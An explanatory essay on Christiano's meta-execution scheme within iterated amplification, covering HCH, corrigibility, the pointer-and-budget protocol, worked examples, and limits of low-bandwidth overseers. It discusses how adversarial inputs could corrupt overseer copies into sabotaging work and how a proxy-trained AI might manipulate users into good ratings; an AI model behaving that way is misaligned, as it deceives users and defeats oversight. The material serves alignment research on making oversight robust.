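# Meta-execution and the competence of an overseer who sees only small pieces

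## Why an overseer might be shown only small pieces

Meta-execution is a scheme for answering a hard question with many copies of one agent, none of which reads the whole question. Each copy sees a short text with pointers to material it has not looked at, and decides from that what to ask or pass on. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the scheme in 2016. It is part of a larger plan for training AI systems that keep doing what their users want even after they become more capable than the people who train them. The limit on what each copy may read is a safety measure, but it probably makes the copies less competent, since people do much of their thinking by taking in a whole page or picture at once.

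The larger plan starts from an ordinary difficulty in machine learning, which is that a developer needs some way of scoring a system in order to train it. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can score the label on a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks that neither can score, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can perform these tasks, or take in enough of the relevant information to judge whether a machine has performed them well. Economic growth over several years might show whether a policy was good, but a system cannot learn much from feedback that slow. Developers therefore tend to use a proxy, something they can measure that usually tracks what they want. The paper gives the example of user satisfaction. A system that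 pushes reported satisfaction high enough may do it by keeping up false appearances, or by manipulating users into giving good ratings.

Christiano's alternative relies on an overseer, a person or a system standing in for one, whose answers define what the AI learns to do. The overseer's judgement therefore has to be good enough for tasks that one person could not manage alone.

### Amplification, distillation and HCH

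Amplification means building a more capable system by letting an agent delegate parts of a task to many copies of itself. Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on the idea, explains it in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. She can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but she won't be able to answer a question about a field of physics she has never heard of. She then gets a hundred assistants, who are copies of her with the same ability and motivation. Each assistant also has fifteen minutes to work, but they run so fast that she sees an answer as soon as she delegates a task. Ought calls this a one-step amplification.

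The hundred assistants add twenty-five hours of work to her fifteen minutes. If each of them can call on a hundred more, the second layer adds 2,500 hours, which is over a year of full-time work, and a third layer adds 250,000. Labour is therefore plentiful, but each worker has little time to understand anything, because nobody in the tree spends more than fifteen minutes on the physics. Ought set out to investigate whether enough short efforts can add up to an expert's answer.

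Christiano called the idealised limit of this process HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a man called Hugh can consult a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Nobody can build HCH, but it interested Christiano as the most precise definition he knew of for what a person would conclude after thinking about a matter far longer and better than any person can.

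A tree of a million workers would be far too expensive to run for every question, and this is where distillation comes in: training a fast model to reproduce what a slower, amplified system does. Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, takes the training of a personal assistant as her example. A human, H, first trains a model A[0] to handle email and schedules as H would. H then works with many copies of A[0], one finding a time for a client's meetings, another balancing the client's budget, and makes better decisions than H could make alone. The developers train a new model, A[1], to give the results of this whole team directly. H works with copies of A[1], and so on:

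A[t+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[t]))

Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. It used a neural network to guide a slow search through possible moves, trained the network to predict the search's choices, then searched again with the improved network. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who has won, amplification has no external standard for a good answer. The standard is implicit in how the human splits up questions and combines the replies.

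Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. Their agent began by answering at random. It first learned to answer questions that need no splitting, then those that split into easy ones, and then progressively harder ones. It learned almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, though each question required about twice as much computation. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, compared with the tens of millions of correct answers needed for direct training. A hand-written program, rather than a person, provided these examples, on problems the researchers already knew how to divide. They say the results don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks. The experiments are evidence that the training loop is stable, given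 a good way of dividing the work.

In that paper, too, the overseer sees only small parts of the material, as needed, because the whole may be too long for one person to read in the time available. A question may concern a hundred-page design document, for example. If length were the only problem, it would make sense to show each overseer as much as time allows. Meta-execution is much stricter than that, because Christiano also worried about how the material might affect the person reading it.

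### The overseer as a weak point

For a tree of copies to be safe, each copy has to be working for the user. Christiano calls such an AI corrigible, a term other writers have often applied to narrower behaviour such as respecting an off-switch. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) describes an AI that helps its users find and correct mistakes they made in building it, keeps them informed, helps them make better decisions, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. In a conversation over a text channel, the setting Christiano usually assumes, this means being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions.

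Christiano thinks this is an easier target than a perfect copy of human values. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants can still work out that the overseer would want the error fixed and would not want to be deceived. It will therefore help with its own correction, and if it designs a successor, it will try to make that one more faithful still. Christiano describes this as a broad basin, meaning that small errors get corrected. Amplification needs something like this because the aims of a large compound of agents may drift from one round to the next, and the compound stays safe only as long as it keeps trying to notice and correct the drift.

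Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the same problem earlier, doubted that corrigibility learned from examples would last. A system might seem corrigible while it is weaker than people, then reconsider the same principle once it is more intelligent and behave in ways nobody foresaw. Christiano replies in *Corrigibility* that the trait would shape how the agent reasons at every step, so there would be no separate principle for it to reconsider. He concedes that learned corrigibility can fail like anything else learned, and that it doesn't adequately protect against such failures, since an agent pushed out of the basin would no longer be drawn back toward corrigibility.

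Christiano imagines that, by chance, an irresistible urge to do harm comes over him on one day in a million. This hardly matters in one person, but in a tree of a million copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such a lapse, the chance of at least one lapse is about 63 percent. He calls the problem of combining agents that are probably corrigible into a more reliably corrigible group "reliability amplification". The natural approach is redundancy. Three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote. If each copy lapses independently with probability p, and two good copies can always outvote a bad one, the group fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is about three in a trillion when p is one in a million.

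This is the best case. Open-ended questions rarely have a single right answer for sound copies to agree on. Suppose a question has ninety-nine acceptable answers and one disastrous one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies that picked well cannot recognise one another's answers as good, the vote cannot bring the risk below one percent. The method also assumes that the copies are about equally clever, since a much cleverer bad copy could sway the other two. Christiano thought these difficulties were probably manageable.

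Redundancy does not, however, protect against an input that reliably turns a cooperative agent into an uncooperative one. Christiano calls such an input an attack. One example would be a clever argument for sabotaging the group's work. Because the copies are identical, an argument that corrupts one will corrupt every copy that reads it. By the formula above, if an input makes each copy fail nine times in ten, a vote among three fails 97 times in a hundred, which is worse than asking one copy. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, adds that the first corrupted copy may pass the harmful material to others. The more copies a problem needs, the more likely it is that one of them meets such an input.

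An overseer's weaknesses can cause problems even without a malicious outsider. A model that learns to imitate a person also learns that person's weaknesses, and a training process that searches hard for whatever wins the person's approval will tend to find inputs on which that approval is worthless. Distillation would then carry the weaknesses into the next round.

Security amplification is the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Christiano's hope depends on harmful inputs being fairly complicated, since a persuasive bad argument takes some length to build. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest input that corrupts one copy of an agent. Suppose also that the copies can break any question into simpler ones until they reach questions of complexity k_0, which are too simple to break down further. If k_0 is below k_A, the group can divide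 a dangerously complicated question until every piece is too simple to corrupt the copy that reads it. Corrupting the group then takes a more complicated input than corrupting one copy. A group made of such groups should be harder still to corrupt, and Christiano hoped that after enough rounds of grouping no feasible attack would remain.

Meta-execution was Christiano's candidate procedure for doing the dividing. Each copy reads only a small piece and uses pointers to refer to what it has not read, so nobody has to take in the whole of a dangerous input. Saunders noticed that many readers, himself included, had instead been picturing an overseer who reads as much as time allows. In the secure version, the overseer may see only items from a fixed, finite set of small inputs, few enough for people to search in advance for harmful ones. By Saunders's account, Christiano thought this the most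 likely defence, but allowed that specially training the distilled model against worst-case inputs might make up for an insecure overseer.

Splitting a task into small pieces does not guarantee that the combined result is safe. Saunders gives the example of an overseer who splits "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to those values?" Each question looks harmless, and an honest copy could answer either. But together they produce an action chosen to score well on an approximate model of the user, which is the proxy problem again. The people who design the splitting therefore have to understand which combinations are dangerous. At best, the method removes only the weaknesses that came from the human, and the learning process may introduce others. Christiano later added a note that he still found the basic approach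 plausible, but that meta-execution could not work alone.

### What the finished system has to match

A company can avoid building a dangerous AI by building something far less capable, such as a spreadsheet. Christiano therefore also requires a safe system to be competitive, meaning about as capable, at about the same cost, as the best system that developers could train without regard to safety. Ideally, the share of resources spent on safety would shrink towards zero as systems grow more powerful. He argues that if safety adds a lot to the cost, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the largest risk, and only regulation or international agreement could prevent this. Such an agreement would be easier to reach if the added cost were small.

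Running costs look like the easier half of this demand. Cotra points out that the distilled agent is just another trained model, so it should be about as quick and cheap to run as any other, though she leaves the cost of training it open. Capability is harder because a distilled model learns from the amplified overseer, and if the tree of copies cannot do a task well, the model has no good examples to imitate.

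The standard is nevertheless more modest than the phrase "an approach to AI alignment" may suggest. On Saunders's reading, Christiano claims only that his approach will produce an agent as capable as some known machine learning algorithm that lacks the safety properties. He does not claim that the agent will never take a catastrophic action or act on a misunderstanding of its user's commands or values. Nor does he claim that it will be able to design its successors or improve itself safely, that it will be more capable than an unaligned competitor, or that it will be able to solve directly every problem a human can solve.

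That last concession means that an overseer restricted to small pieces may lose some human skills without refuting the plan. But if developers can give a rival system the same skills by ordinary training, with no restriction on what anyone reads, the restricted system has to regain them some other way or it won't be competitive. Christiano had seen this tension by January 2016, when he defined HCH. He wrote that a more guarded human at the centre makes the whole system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests, and he did not know whether a prudent person could have both the capability and the safety. Meta-execution raises the more specific question of whether a system built from many copies of an overseer can keep its full competence if the overseer stays safe by seeing very little.

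## How meta-execution works, step by step

In HCH, each copy answers the question it receives. In meta-execution, a copy carries out the process of deciding what the system should do, one small step at a time, by answering questions of the form "what should happen next?" rather than making the decision itself.

Christiano published the idea on his Medium blog in the autumn of 2016. His essay on security amplification, first published on 26 October that year, already relies on it. The AI Alignment Forum versions are from a series that reprinted his posts over the winter of 2018–19. In a roundup of the blog, *my recent posts*, he calls meta-execution his leading contender for making a group of copies both more capable and harder to attack, but adds that it is "totally unclear how well it can work".

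### Messages, pointers and four operations

Everything in the system is either a message or an agent. A message is text with pointers to other messages or agents. A pointer is a label that an agent can mention or pass on without looking at what it refers to. An agent that reads "What is the largest number in #3?" learns that #3 should contain numbers, but not which numbers or how many. The message that #3 refers to can also contain pointers, so a tree of short messages can represent an object of any size.

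Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of an agent asked to summarise a novel, book #1. When the agent looks at #1, it sees the opening sentence and a pointer to the rest. Following that pointer brings up the next sentence and another pointer, and so on. Without pointers, the request would have to include the text of the whole book. Answers need pointers for the same reason. Ought (2018) pointed out in a talk on the project that one agent could not ask another to write an essay if the finished essay had to fit into a short reply.

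Pointers to agents are useful when text alone is not enough. One of Christiano's examples is a request for the smallest item in a list "according to" a particular agent. Whoever gets this message can send that agent any two items and ask which is smaller, without knowing what kind of thing the items are.

The first message in any computation represents the question "what should be done?" In full it might read: "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?" The input is whatever has just arrived from the user, and the state is whatever the system remembers from before. One agent sees this message and nothing else. It then has four operations to choose from:

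- look at another part of the tree by following a pointer;
- create a new agent and receive a pointer to it;
- send a message to an agent and see the reply;
- reply, which ends its own work and sends a message back to whoever asked.

After each operation, the agent sees the result and chooses the next operation. The agents it consults have the same four operations, so they can consult others. When the first agent replies, the whole system does what the reply specifies.

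Christiano adds a budget so that this cannot go on forever. The first agent starts with a fixed number of operations, a billion in his example. Looking at something uses one operation, and so does sending a message. The sender must also give the recipient part of its remaining budget, and the recipient may return what it doesn't use. An agent with nothing left must reply at once, though its reply may be an error message that explains why it ran out and asks for more.

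### Why nothing ever changes

Messages don't change once they exist. If an agent asks another to sort list #5, the reply might be "The sorted version is #8", and #5 still refers to the unsorted list. Agents don't change either. Christiano assumes that they are software, so a developer can save and copy one at any moment. In his implementation, *alba*, a question to agent @7 brings a reply from a new agent, @8, who remembers the exchange. Agent @7 still exists and has no memory of it. Anyone can then continue the conversation with @8 or go back to @7 for a fresh opinion.

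Programmers call this style functional, and Christiano compares his scheme to the programming language Lisp. He argues that the functional style requires the agents to understand less. In a program that may overwrite its own memory, each part relies on expectations about what the other parts may change, and when. If the agent sorting #5 had rearranged the original list, another agent halfway through reading #5 would have lost its place. Whether the sorter had done anything wrong would depend on the rules the two agents shared.

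Every program of this kind has its own rules, which the agents in meta-execution would have to know before the computation began. The designers would therefore need to find one set of rules that suited every possible task and build it into the agent. In a functional design, an agent cannot alter an object, so it never needs to know how others will use that object. It only has to work out which reply would be accurate and helpful, and Christiano thinks we already have an implicit notion of what those words mean for questions and conversations. Ought similarly describes the agent's whole duty as returning whatever is most helpful to the agent that created it.

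Christiano presents this as an argument from simplicity. He concedes that many other models of computation look equally suitable at first, and invites readers to suggest one that is as natural. The word "helpful" leaves an agent with a good deal to work out. For example, an agent asked "How big is a football field?" does not know whether the asker wants square metres or acres. Ought suggests giving the agent a pointer to the computation that led to the question, so that it can ask other agents which unit would be most useful.

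Nobody can save a person's state of mind and return to it more than once, as they could with software. When people play the agents, Ought would therefore give each saved state to a different person, who reads the written record and continues from there. Anything the previous person thought but did not write down is lost. Ought thinks this is probably acceptable if people can leave notes for their successors.

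### Finding the largest of four numbers

In an invented example of how the rules fit together, a user asks for the largest of 31, 47, 12 and 40, and the system stores the request as nine short messages.

| Pointer | Message |
|---|---|
| #1 | Nothing to remember yet |
| #2 | What is the largest number in #3? |
| #3 | The numbers in #4, followed by the numbers in #5 |
| #4 | The pair #6 and #7 |
| #5 | The pair #8 and #9 |
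| #6 | 31 |
| #7 | 47 |
| #8 | 12 |
| #9 | 40 |

The root agent starts with 20 operations and one message: "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?" It will create three other agents, here called left, right and final after the work they do. Under Christiano's rules, each look and each message sent uses one operation. Creating an agent, reading an incoming message and replying use none. The last column shows how many operations the acting agent has left after each step. Each pointer keeps the same number throughout for readability, although in practice each agent may have its own numbering.

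| Step | Agent | Operation | Result | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root | Looks at #2 | "What is the largest number in #3?" | 19 |
| 2 | Root | Looks at #3 | "The numbers in #4, followed by the numbers in #5" | 18 |
| 3 | Root | Creates the left agent and sends it "Which is the largest number in #4?" with 5 operations | Root waits | 12 |
| 4 | Left | Looks at #4 | "The pair #6 and #7" | 4 |
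| 5 | Left | Looks at #6 | "31" | 3 |
| 6 | Left | Looks at #7 | "47" | 2 |
| 7 | Left | Replies "The largest is #7" and returns 2 operations | Root has 14 | 0 |
| 8 | Root | Creates the right agent and sends it "Which is the largest number in #5?" with 5 operations | Root waits | 8 |
| 9 | Right | Looks at #5 | "The pair #8 and #9" | 4 |
| 10 | Right | Looks at #8 | "12" | 3 |
| 11 | Right | Looks at #9 | "40" | 2 |
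| 12 | Right | Replies "The largest is #9" and returns 2 operations | Root has 10 | 0 |
| 13 | Root | Creates the final agent and sends it "Which is larger, #7 or #9?" with 5 operations | Root waits | 4 |
| 14 | Final | Looks at #7 | "47" | 4 |
| 15 | Final | Looks at #9 | "40" | 3 |
| 16 | Final | Replies "#7 is larger" and returns 3 operations | Root has 7 | 0 |
| 17 | Root | Replies "Output the number #7 and stay in state #1" | The computation ends | 7 |

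The four agents used 13 operations, ten to look and three to send messages. None of them saw more than two of the numbers, and the root agent, which gave the answer, saw none. It could pass #7 and #9 to the final agent because replies, like questions, can contain pointers.

The method also works on longer lists. If n is a power of two and the agents keep halving the list until they reach pairs, finding the largest of n numbers takes 4.5n − 6 operations, plus one the root agent uses to read the question. For about a million numbers, that comes to 4.7 million operations, well within Christiano's billion. Each agent still only looks at one message and sends three, looks at a pair and its two numbers, or compares two numbers.

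### From a reply to an action

The root agent's reply is still a message containing pointers, but the user needs to see the characters "47". Christiano turns the message into an action by having the system ask first what string the agent should output, and then what state the agent should end up in.

The reply to the first question is another message, perhaps "the number #7 in decimal digits". The system asks for the first character of this string, then for the rest of the string, and repeats this until nothing remains. For each character it asks for the ASCII code, the number that represents the character in a computer. It can read the code by asking whether the number is zero and whether it is even or odd, then asking the same about half the number, rounded down, until it reaches zero. For the character "4", whose code is 52, the answers are even, even, odd, even, odd, odd and then zero,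 which give the binary digits of 52 from last to first.

All these questions can be put in yes-or-no form. If an agent replies with anything other than yes or no, the system repeats the question. The program that runs the agents therefore only has to recognise two words, and the agents do any interpreting of sentences. Their extra work takes additional operations, which the 13 above do not include.

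The state doesn't need that treatment, because it is already a message. The system stores it unchanged, and it becomes #1 when the next input arrives. There was nothing to remember in the example, but in a longer conversation the state might be a large tree that describes everything the user has said so far.

### Who knew how to split the task

After looking at #3 once, the root agent divided the job correctly because it already knew, as most adults would, that the largest number in a list is the larger of its two halves' maximums. None of the four operations supplied that knowledge.

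The operations are enough to carry out any known method. Ought shows this with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on a long tape. Each agent can perform one step of the machine, and needs to see only the current position on the tape. Computer scientists call such a system universal because it can run any program it is given. Christiano needs a much stronger kind of universality from an overseer, since nobody will be there to provide the program. Ought explains that when the system can't solve a problem, it is because the agents "can't come up with the program by composing short-term tasks".

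Ought proposes making the choice of method a task in itself. The root agent first asks "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and gets back a pointer, #2, to a description of an approach. It then asks for the result of applying approach #2 to problem #1. With a larger budget for the first question, the agents might find a radically different approach. They can also ask how best to look for approaches.

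This may well improve on the root agent's first idea, but agents who see only small pieces still have to answer the question about approaches. Ought does not expect that to be easy. The talk discusses how agents might work out the meaning of a sentence through many small tasks, and it describes finding the right decomposition as "substantially harder" than understanding the sentence. Choosing a method was trivial in the example above, but it could be most of the work in a task like advising a government.

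A good method also needs agents who apply it correctly. If the left agent had misread its pair and replied with #6, the final agent would have compared 31 with 40, and the system would have told the user that the largest number was 40. The root agent would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, since it never looked at a number. Ought notes that a bad split or a careless answer anywhere in the tree can spoil the result, unless the agents who use the answer are careful.

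Ought considers two remedies. One is to keep every piece of work open after its first answer, so that later workers can improve it and pass the changes on to whoever relied on it. The other, called reflection, gives an agent a pointer to the record of the whole computation. The agent can then ask others to examine the record, for instance to check whether any part of the computation searched through more than a million possibilities. But those others also see only small pieces, so Ought suspects a circular difficulty. Agents who could reason well about large computations in small pieces could fix whatever stops them from solving hard problems that way, but they may need the fix before they can reason that well.

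### What the scheme adds to HCH

Christiano describes meta-execution as "annotated functional programming + strong HCH + a level of indirection". Each part adds something to plain HCH, in which a person asks a copy of themselves a question in ordinary text, gets an answer, and has no further contact with that copy.

He calls the system of nested messages annotated functional programming. Ought points out that even sorting a million items would be infeasible without it.

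Strong HCH allows follow-up questions. Someone who has asked an agent about the size of an American football field can then ask "What about a soccer field?", and the agent will understand that the question is about size. Messages can also contain pointers to several agents, so one agent can ask another to hold a debate between two more and report their arguments.

An agent with a memory creates a problem that plain HCH does not have. If one very capable agent can answer question after question, the other agents might as well leave the whole task to it. That agent would then gradually see all the information that the scheme was meant to divide among many agents. To prevent this, the scheme would have to limit the total amount an agent sees from its creation onward, not just how much it sees at a time.

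The level of indirection is the least obvious of the three. Ought explains it by starting with any mechanism M that combines the work of a person H. Each time M calls on H, it shows H a context, such as a question with some notes, and H chooses an action, such as asking a sub-question. The resulting system is M(H). Meta-execution replaces H with M(H), so the whole system becomes M(M(H)). Instead of showing H a context, the outer M hides it behind a pointer and asks M(H), "What action should we take in context #1?" H still makes every choice at the lowest level, but those choices are now about how to examine a context and select an action for it.

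In the example with four numbers, all 17 steps make up one such choice. A version with pointers but no indirection would have started by showing the root agent the question "What is the largest number in #3?" Meta-execution instead started with the user's question behind pointer #2. The root agent opened #2 immediately, which was harmless there but would not be if the question's wording were an attack.

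To illustrate how agents might handle a more dangerous sentence, Christiano imagines an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". The sentence arrives as a list of characters behind a pointer. The agents group the characters into words, and each word gets a copy of the agent that has seen it and can answer questions about it. Other agents then build a description of the meaning from pointers: someone lacks a certain property, the property is that of doing some activity, and so on. The system could therefore understand the sentence without any agent reading the whole phrase. Christiano offers this as a reason to think the defence is plausible, but says he cannot make the case convincingly. His largest doubt is whether meta-execution can work at all while the system keeps its original aims.

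Donovan, in *what does meta execution without indirection look like*, asked whether the nested messages and HCH mainly make the system more capable, while the indirection mainly makes it more secure. Ought's explanation mostly supports this, since hiding the context lets agents analyse harmful material piece by piece. But indirection also lets the system reuse earlier work, because an agent that leaves most of its pointers closed will repeatedly find itself in the same situation, even when the material behind the pointers is different.

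### The code

Christiano wrote the *alba* repository to specify exactly how his wider training scheme would work, and anyone with Python can use it to play the part of an agent. It defines amplification as Meta(HCH(A)), where agent A works inside HCH and Meta adds the level of indirection. The user sees a message and types commands such as "view #3", or "ask" followed by a question. The "ask" command creates a new agent and sends it the question. The repository also has a simple stand-in for machine learning that memorises what the user does and consults the user only in new situations. Christiano wrote that the version with the memoriser would work, "but good luck getting it to do anything". He also warned that the scheme had "deal-breaking problems" and that a powerful AI trained in this way would definitely not be aligned.

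He had also spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in an earlier programming project called dwimmer. The experience left him considerably more optimistic that agents could handle material piece by piece, but unsure whether meta-execution was a practical way to automate programming in the short term. These are his impressions of his own tool, and he gives no measurements to support them.

In May 2018, Ought released *Patchwork*, a program designed to support several users, though at first it ran only from the command line. It shows a person a question, a scratchpad for notes, and any sub-questions asked so far. The answers to the sub-questions stay locked behind pointers until the person opens them. The person can ask a sub-question, rewrite the notes, unlock a pointer, or answer the question. They can also include a locked answer in another question before anyone has worked it out,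 so they can set up a chain of three questions and wait only for the last answer.

Patchwork is built on the assumption that a person who sees exactly the same screen twice will do the same thing both times, so it stores each action and repeats it when the same screen comes up again. In the example with four numbers, this would have saved some of the right agent's work. If each agent numbers its own pointers from one, the left and right agents start with the same question, "Which is the largest number in #1?", and both see "The pair #2 and #3" when they look. The program could therefore repeat the left agent's first two looks for the right agent. Their screens first differ when one agent sees 31 and the other sees 12.

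Patchwork has no budgets, so it needs a special check to stop these automatic actions from repeating endlessly. Budgets would prevent this but make actions harder to reuse, because two otherwise identical screens would count as different if one agent had one more operation left. Christiano worked around this in some of his programs by showing agents their budget only to the nearest power of ten. Patchwork also can't mark an answer as failed, so a person who passes on a locked answer may unknowingly pass on a failure, for example by asking someone to multiply seven by "I can't answer that question".

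Ought called the program a test bed for HCH and doubted that it could support a complete version. The program has recursion and pointers but lacks conversations with the same agent and the level of indirection, so it implements only part of meta-execution. Ought later built Affable, a successor written in Haskell, and Mosaic, a prototype web application for splitting up questions with pointers.

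## How little a low-bandwidth overseer may see

The four operations of meta-execution do not limit how much text an agent may read at once. An agent could read a whole chapter if it were stored as one message. The security argument needs a limit. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders distinguishes two versions of Christiano's plan by the kind of limit each has.

A high-bandwidth overseer has somewhere between fifteen minutes and a day. It may read as much of the input as time allows and look at the results of any task it delegates. It takes requests in ordinary language and is mainly required to try to be helpful.

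A low-bandwidth overseer may only see inputs from a fixed, finite set, however much time it has. This limit applies to the replies it gets as well as the question it starts with. It can pass on anything else by pointer, without reading it.

The two versions make different demands on how people split up a task. For the high-bandwidth overseer, Saunders asks whether the pieces can be a reasonable size. His test case is a mathematics textbook problem that a person must solve in fifteen minutes by delegating to others who don't understand the material and have only fifteen minutes each with the book. This may be impossible, but people can at least work out much of the method as they go. For a difficult decision, they might summarize everything relevant and give the summary to a very competent person, who could choose well without any theory of how to make decisions.

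No such summary would fit into the inputs a low-bandwidth overseer may see, so the designers have to solve several problems before training begins. They need a way of splitting tasks into tiny pieces that is corrigible and can handle enough tasks. To judge whether it is corrigible, they need a more precise definition of "corrigible" than anyone has yet given. They also need to understand how people settle philosophical questions (Saunders calls this "meta-philosophy") well enough to write it out as an explicit procedure. He compares this to specifying a program, far too large to run, that would output what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hoped to find by research, such as the criteria for a good theory of decision-making. Describing such a program may be easier than finding the right theory directly.

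Saunders therefore thinks it is misleading to describe the low-bandwidth version as an AI that learns from people how to reason. People would first have to make their reasoning explicit, and the AI would learn the explicit version. One reader replied that the division is less neat, since splitting work into fifteen-minute pieces also takes a lot of explicit reasoning. Another agreed that the difference is one of degree, but pointed out that the less each overseer sees, the less we can rely on our ordinary sense of what a large group of people could do.

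### Evidence for one version is not evidence for the other

Developers could build a form of the high-bandwidth version with existing methods, and its overseers would bring ordinary common sense about what people want. However, one corrupted copy can corrupt others. The low-bandwidth version is meant to prevent this, but the case for its competence rests largely on Christiano's intuitions. Saunders warns against combining the arguments for the two versions. Someone who finds the plan plausible while picturing people with fifteen minutes each, and then grows more confident because of Christiano's optimism, is treating evidence about two different systems as if it were about one. After separating the two, Saunders became more nervous about whether the plan would work.

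A high-bandwidth overseer can use any method open to a low-bandwidth one, so if the high-bandwidth version can't do a task, the low-bandwidth version can't either. But even if people can solve a problem in fifteen-minute pieces, the low-bandwidth version may not be able to, because someone still has to show that each piece divides into tiny ones.

Readers of Saunders's post also discussed a hybrid, in which developers would first build a high-bandwidth system and then have it design the low-bandwidth overseer. This could help if people are not clever enough to design the overseer unaided. But if a harmful input had corrupted the first system, its design might contain that input and corrupt whoever checked it. One possible answer is that the first system would not have to be very large. A tree of 10²⁰ copies might be almost certain to fail somewhere, while a tree of 10¹⁵ copies might be safe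 and still large enough to produce a good design. Nobody in the discussion offered a way to find out whether a tree can be both small enough to be safe and large enough to design the overseer well.

Meta-execution does not strictly require a low-bandwidth overseer. The same discussion gives the example of an overseer who has time to read only one chapter of a mathematics textbook. One chapter may not provide the concepts needed for a hard problem, so this overseer would also have to work with pointers to things they don't understand. But the reason would be lack of time, and the security argument would not apply.

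### What fits into the allowance

Christiano said he would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ (a hundred million) queries contained no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He did not know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear. Saunders converts these figures into amounts of material an overseer might see at once.

| Kind of input | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs |
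|---|---|---|
| Bits of information | About 27 | About 100 |
| Pixels in sixteen shades of grey (4 bits each) | 6 | 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |

He also gives a range of 10 to 38 words for typical English text, which is more predictable than words in any order. This range implies about 2.6 bits per word and is probably too high. A common estimate for English is nearer one bit per letter, which would roughly halve both figures.

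These lengths apply when every combination of pixels, letters or words is allowed. The limit is on the number of different inputs, so the set of allowed inputs can include some long questions if it leaves out most others. Christiano pictures an overseer who can respond only to the billion most common queries, and many of those would be complete sentences. Pointers help because "When did #1 happen?" counts as one input, whatever #1 refers to. It also helps if each agent numbers its own pointers from one. If the labels ran into the millions, the same question would take up millions of places in the set.

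Suppose an overseer has to compare two whole numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ possible pairs, so an overseer who looked at both numbers together would use the entire allowance on this one kind of question, and could not compare five-digit numbers at all. Each number can instead be stored as a list of digits behind pointers. One agent compares the first digits, and if they are equal, another agent compares the next two. There are only a hundred possible pairs of digits, and the same hundred are enough for numbers of any length, once the agents have checked that the two lists are equally long.

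Nothing is lost in this case, because people know a method for comparing numbers digit by digit. It is harder to recognise a photograph from six grey pixels at a time, or to translate a sentence without reading it whole.

### Replacing the person with a table

If the set of possible inputs is finite, developers could in principle show a person every input and record each response in a table. They could then replace the person with the table, and the system would behave exactly as before. If the person sometimes responds differently to the same input, the table can record how often each response occurs.

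For this to work, each entry must cover everything an agent has seen since its creation. Someone who reads "47" will respond differently depending on whether the question was about the larger of two numbers or a street address. So an agent that opens several messages in turn uses up combinations, just as the agent comparing four-digit numbers did.

Saunders uses the table to test people's intuitions. A lookup table can only return what is already written in it, and it behaves identically to a low-bandwidth overseer. So anyone who doubts that many copies of the table could do a given task should also doubt that the overseer could do it. People who instead picture a very large organisation of thoughtful people may easily feel that it could solve almost any problem, because someone would notice a mistake, have a hunch or remember a similar case.

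The comparison does not prove that the overseer is weak, since engineers build computers from logic gates, each of which is equivalent to a table with four rows. Each entry in the overseer's table contributes very little, so the competence would have to come almost entirely from how the entries refer questions to one another. Engineers design that arrangement for a chip, but in meta-execution the entries themselves have to produce it. Whether any such table can be universal is a separate question.

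*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, lists a version of this difficulty among the plan's main open problems. The problem is whether people can safely divide all the tasks that matter without in effect using "human transistors" to build a safe AGI (an AI with general abilities at least as broad as a person's). If each person does only what a transistor does, whoever designed the circuit has already solved the problem of building a safe AGI, and amplification has contributed little.

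### Five things to establish

Christiano lists five things that his plan of dividing dangerous questions into harmless pieces requires:

1. a procedure for breaking questions down;
2. a suitable definition of complexity;
3. an argument that every question above some basic level of complexity, k_0, breaks into strictly simpler ones;
4. an argument that every question below that level is safe to read;
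5. an argument that a group behaves corrigibly whenever all its members do.

The definition of complexity and the argument that questions get simpler are purely about safety. They make each question small enough for someone to vouch for its safety, but they don't guarantee that the combined answers will be any good. Competence enters mainly through the procedure, since the pieces have to add up to an answer. If a group responded to every request by asking for the first word of the question and then replying "I don't know", its questions would get simpler and its members would stay honest, but it would be useless. Christiano separately discusses the reasons for thinking that tasks can be broken down at all, under the heading of universality.

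Meta-execution is his candidate for the procedure. To define complexity, he first imagines that someone asks him to pick a query at random, where a query is anything one can ask over a text channel.

### Complexity as rarity

Christiano imagines picking a query by a strategy chosen at random from all those that are not deliberately harmful. He might type a random string of characters, ask about an event in his own life, or divide all possible questions into categories and flip a coin to choose among them. He supposes that half the time he uses the most important strategy, which is to pick a random query and then pick one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it.

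Let µ(Q) be the probability that this process produces the query Q. Its complexity is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Complexity here measures how rare a query is, in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A query that would turn up once in about a million (2²⁰) attempts has a complexity of 20 bits, and each further bit makes a query half as likely. A long but familiar question can therefore be less complex than a short string of nonsense.

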